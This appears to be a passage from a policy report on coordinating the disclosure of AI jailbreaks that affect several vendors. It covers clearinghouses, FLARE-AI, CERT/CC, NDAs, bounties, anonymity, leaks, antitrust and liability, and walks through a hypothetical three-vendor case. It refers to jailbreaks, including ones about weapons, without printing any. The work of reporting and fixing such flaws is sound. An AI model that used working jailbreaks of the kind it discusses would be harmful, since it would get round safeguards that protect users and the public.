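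Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a Disclosure Coordination Center, "a sort of public clearinghouse" that would send each report to everyone who might need to act, including data suppliers, model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the length of that delay and help handle requests for more time. It would also record what developers had done about each flaw.

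The center's power to set the delay would make the biggest difference for shared flaws. The center could give Birch until 15 May without Alder's agreement, and it could publish even if Cedar never replied. But it couldn't cancel an NDA that the researcher had already signed. FLARE-AI provides the standard report and the routing, and CERT/CC does much of what the center would do for the cases it accepts.

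Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to change their own programs first. The companies would narrow their NDAs to explicitly let researchers report a jailbreak to every developer whose models it affects. They would also publish their criteria for severe jailbreaks in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them. Currently, one developer may give its highest rating to a jailbreak that another considers minor, so vendors can disagree about how urgently to fix the same flaw.

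Ideally, a researcher who disputed a rating could appeal to an independent expert, similar to the panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed for reviewing rejected reports. The company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and it would include these decisions in its published statistics.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks as a medium-term measure. It would accept reports all year and grade them on one scale. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterward, it would help the researcher publish, and it would release statistics on how quickly developers had fixed jailbreaks in each model.

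The clearinghouse would also pay a bounty funded by the participating companies, which would remove the financial reason to tell only one vendor. This funding would make the clearinghouse dependent on the companies it monitors, so they would need to commit the money in advance and have no say over individual payments.

The two plans differ on anonymity. Longpre and Appel want companies to accept anonymous reports, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to verify the identity of everyone who submits one. An organization that collects working jailbreaks for weapons questions has good reason to know who is submitting them, but researchers who fear losing their accounts may decide not to report. The clearinghouse could verify their identities and keep their names from the vendors. CERT/CC already passes on reports without the researcher's name.

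### Published policies and sharing between companies

Evaluators can make multi-vendor cases more predictable by announcing their terms in advance. AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and requires evaluators to publish a disclosure policy. If the researcher in the example worked under a policy like Transluce's, with its usual limit of 60 days, all three companies could estimate her publication date before they received the report. But the requirement applies to evaluators, so it doesn't oblige Cedar to answer. A vendor can still insist on an NDA in return for special access.

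AI companies can also warn each other directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has brokered an agreement to share information among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If an NDA prevented a researcher from telling OpenAI about a jailbreak she had reported to Anthropic, Anthropic might be able to tell OpenAI instead.

This could be the fastest way to protect users of the members' models, but the researcher can't require a company to share her finding and may never learn whether it did. Companies outside the agreement might not get a warning. Sharing the flaw also doesn't bring it closer to publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the agreement reduces the need for a clearinghouse.

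### Leaks, cost, antitrust and liability

A central collection of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for attackers, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. FLARE-AI reduces this danger by not storing reports centrally. Researchers decide who receives a report, but each recipient keeps a copy. If ten recipients each had a 1% chance of leaking it during the embargo, the chance of a leak would be nearly 10%. Researchers should therefore send the full method only to vendors whose models they have reason to think are affected, and send databases a summary.

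The proposed clearinghouse would be harder to protect because it would hold jailbreaks and might host shared data for training safeguards. It could delete full prompts once every vendor had a fix, but it would then have less material for testing later models. FIRST suggests that groups sharing confidential reports consider expelling members that leak them, which gives companies a reason to be careful but doesn't undo a leak.

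Workload is a problem for both coordinators and vendors. CERT/CC already turns down some valid cases because its staff are short of time, and easier reporting would bring it more cases. Security researchers warned the FLARE-AI team that reports with only slightly different prompts could flood the system. They suggested software that recognizes similar reports, which would help but could also discard a report of a new jailbreak that resembles an old one.

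Longpre and colleagues worry that large companies will benefit most from FLARE-AI because they have the resources to connect their systems to it, while small developers face higher barriers. The tool can also send reports by email, so a small company can take part without building anything. The company still needs someone to read the reports, and the people responsible for Cedar may have other jobs.

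Antitrust law could make companies wary of sharing flaw reports with each other, because it restricts agreements between competitors. In 2014, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A report on a cyber jailbreak seems close to that kind of information, but a report on a jailbreak involving biology or hate speech is less clearly covered. The antitrust risk would grow if the companies also discussed prices, release dates or a joint refusal to fix something. They could reduce it by sharing only technical details and sending them through an independent coordinator, which would also give them fewer occasions to discuss other subjects.

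Fear of liability may be the hardest objection to overcome, since records of known risks could help people who sue a developer. OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favor of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it retreated from that position after public criticism. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the testimony as a sign that companies take liability seriously.

Sharing a report among vendors could increase this fear. Each would receive a dated warning, and a court could compare how they responded. If Alder blocked the jailbreak in 20 days, Birch might have to explain why it needed 75. Some vendors may therefore refuse to join a clearinghouse, but a researcher or CERT/CC could still email them. A vendor that ignored a warning its competitors acted on would probably be in a worse position in court than one that tried to fix the flaw.
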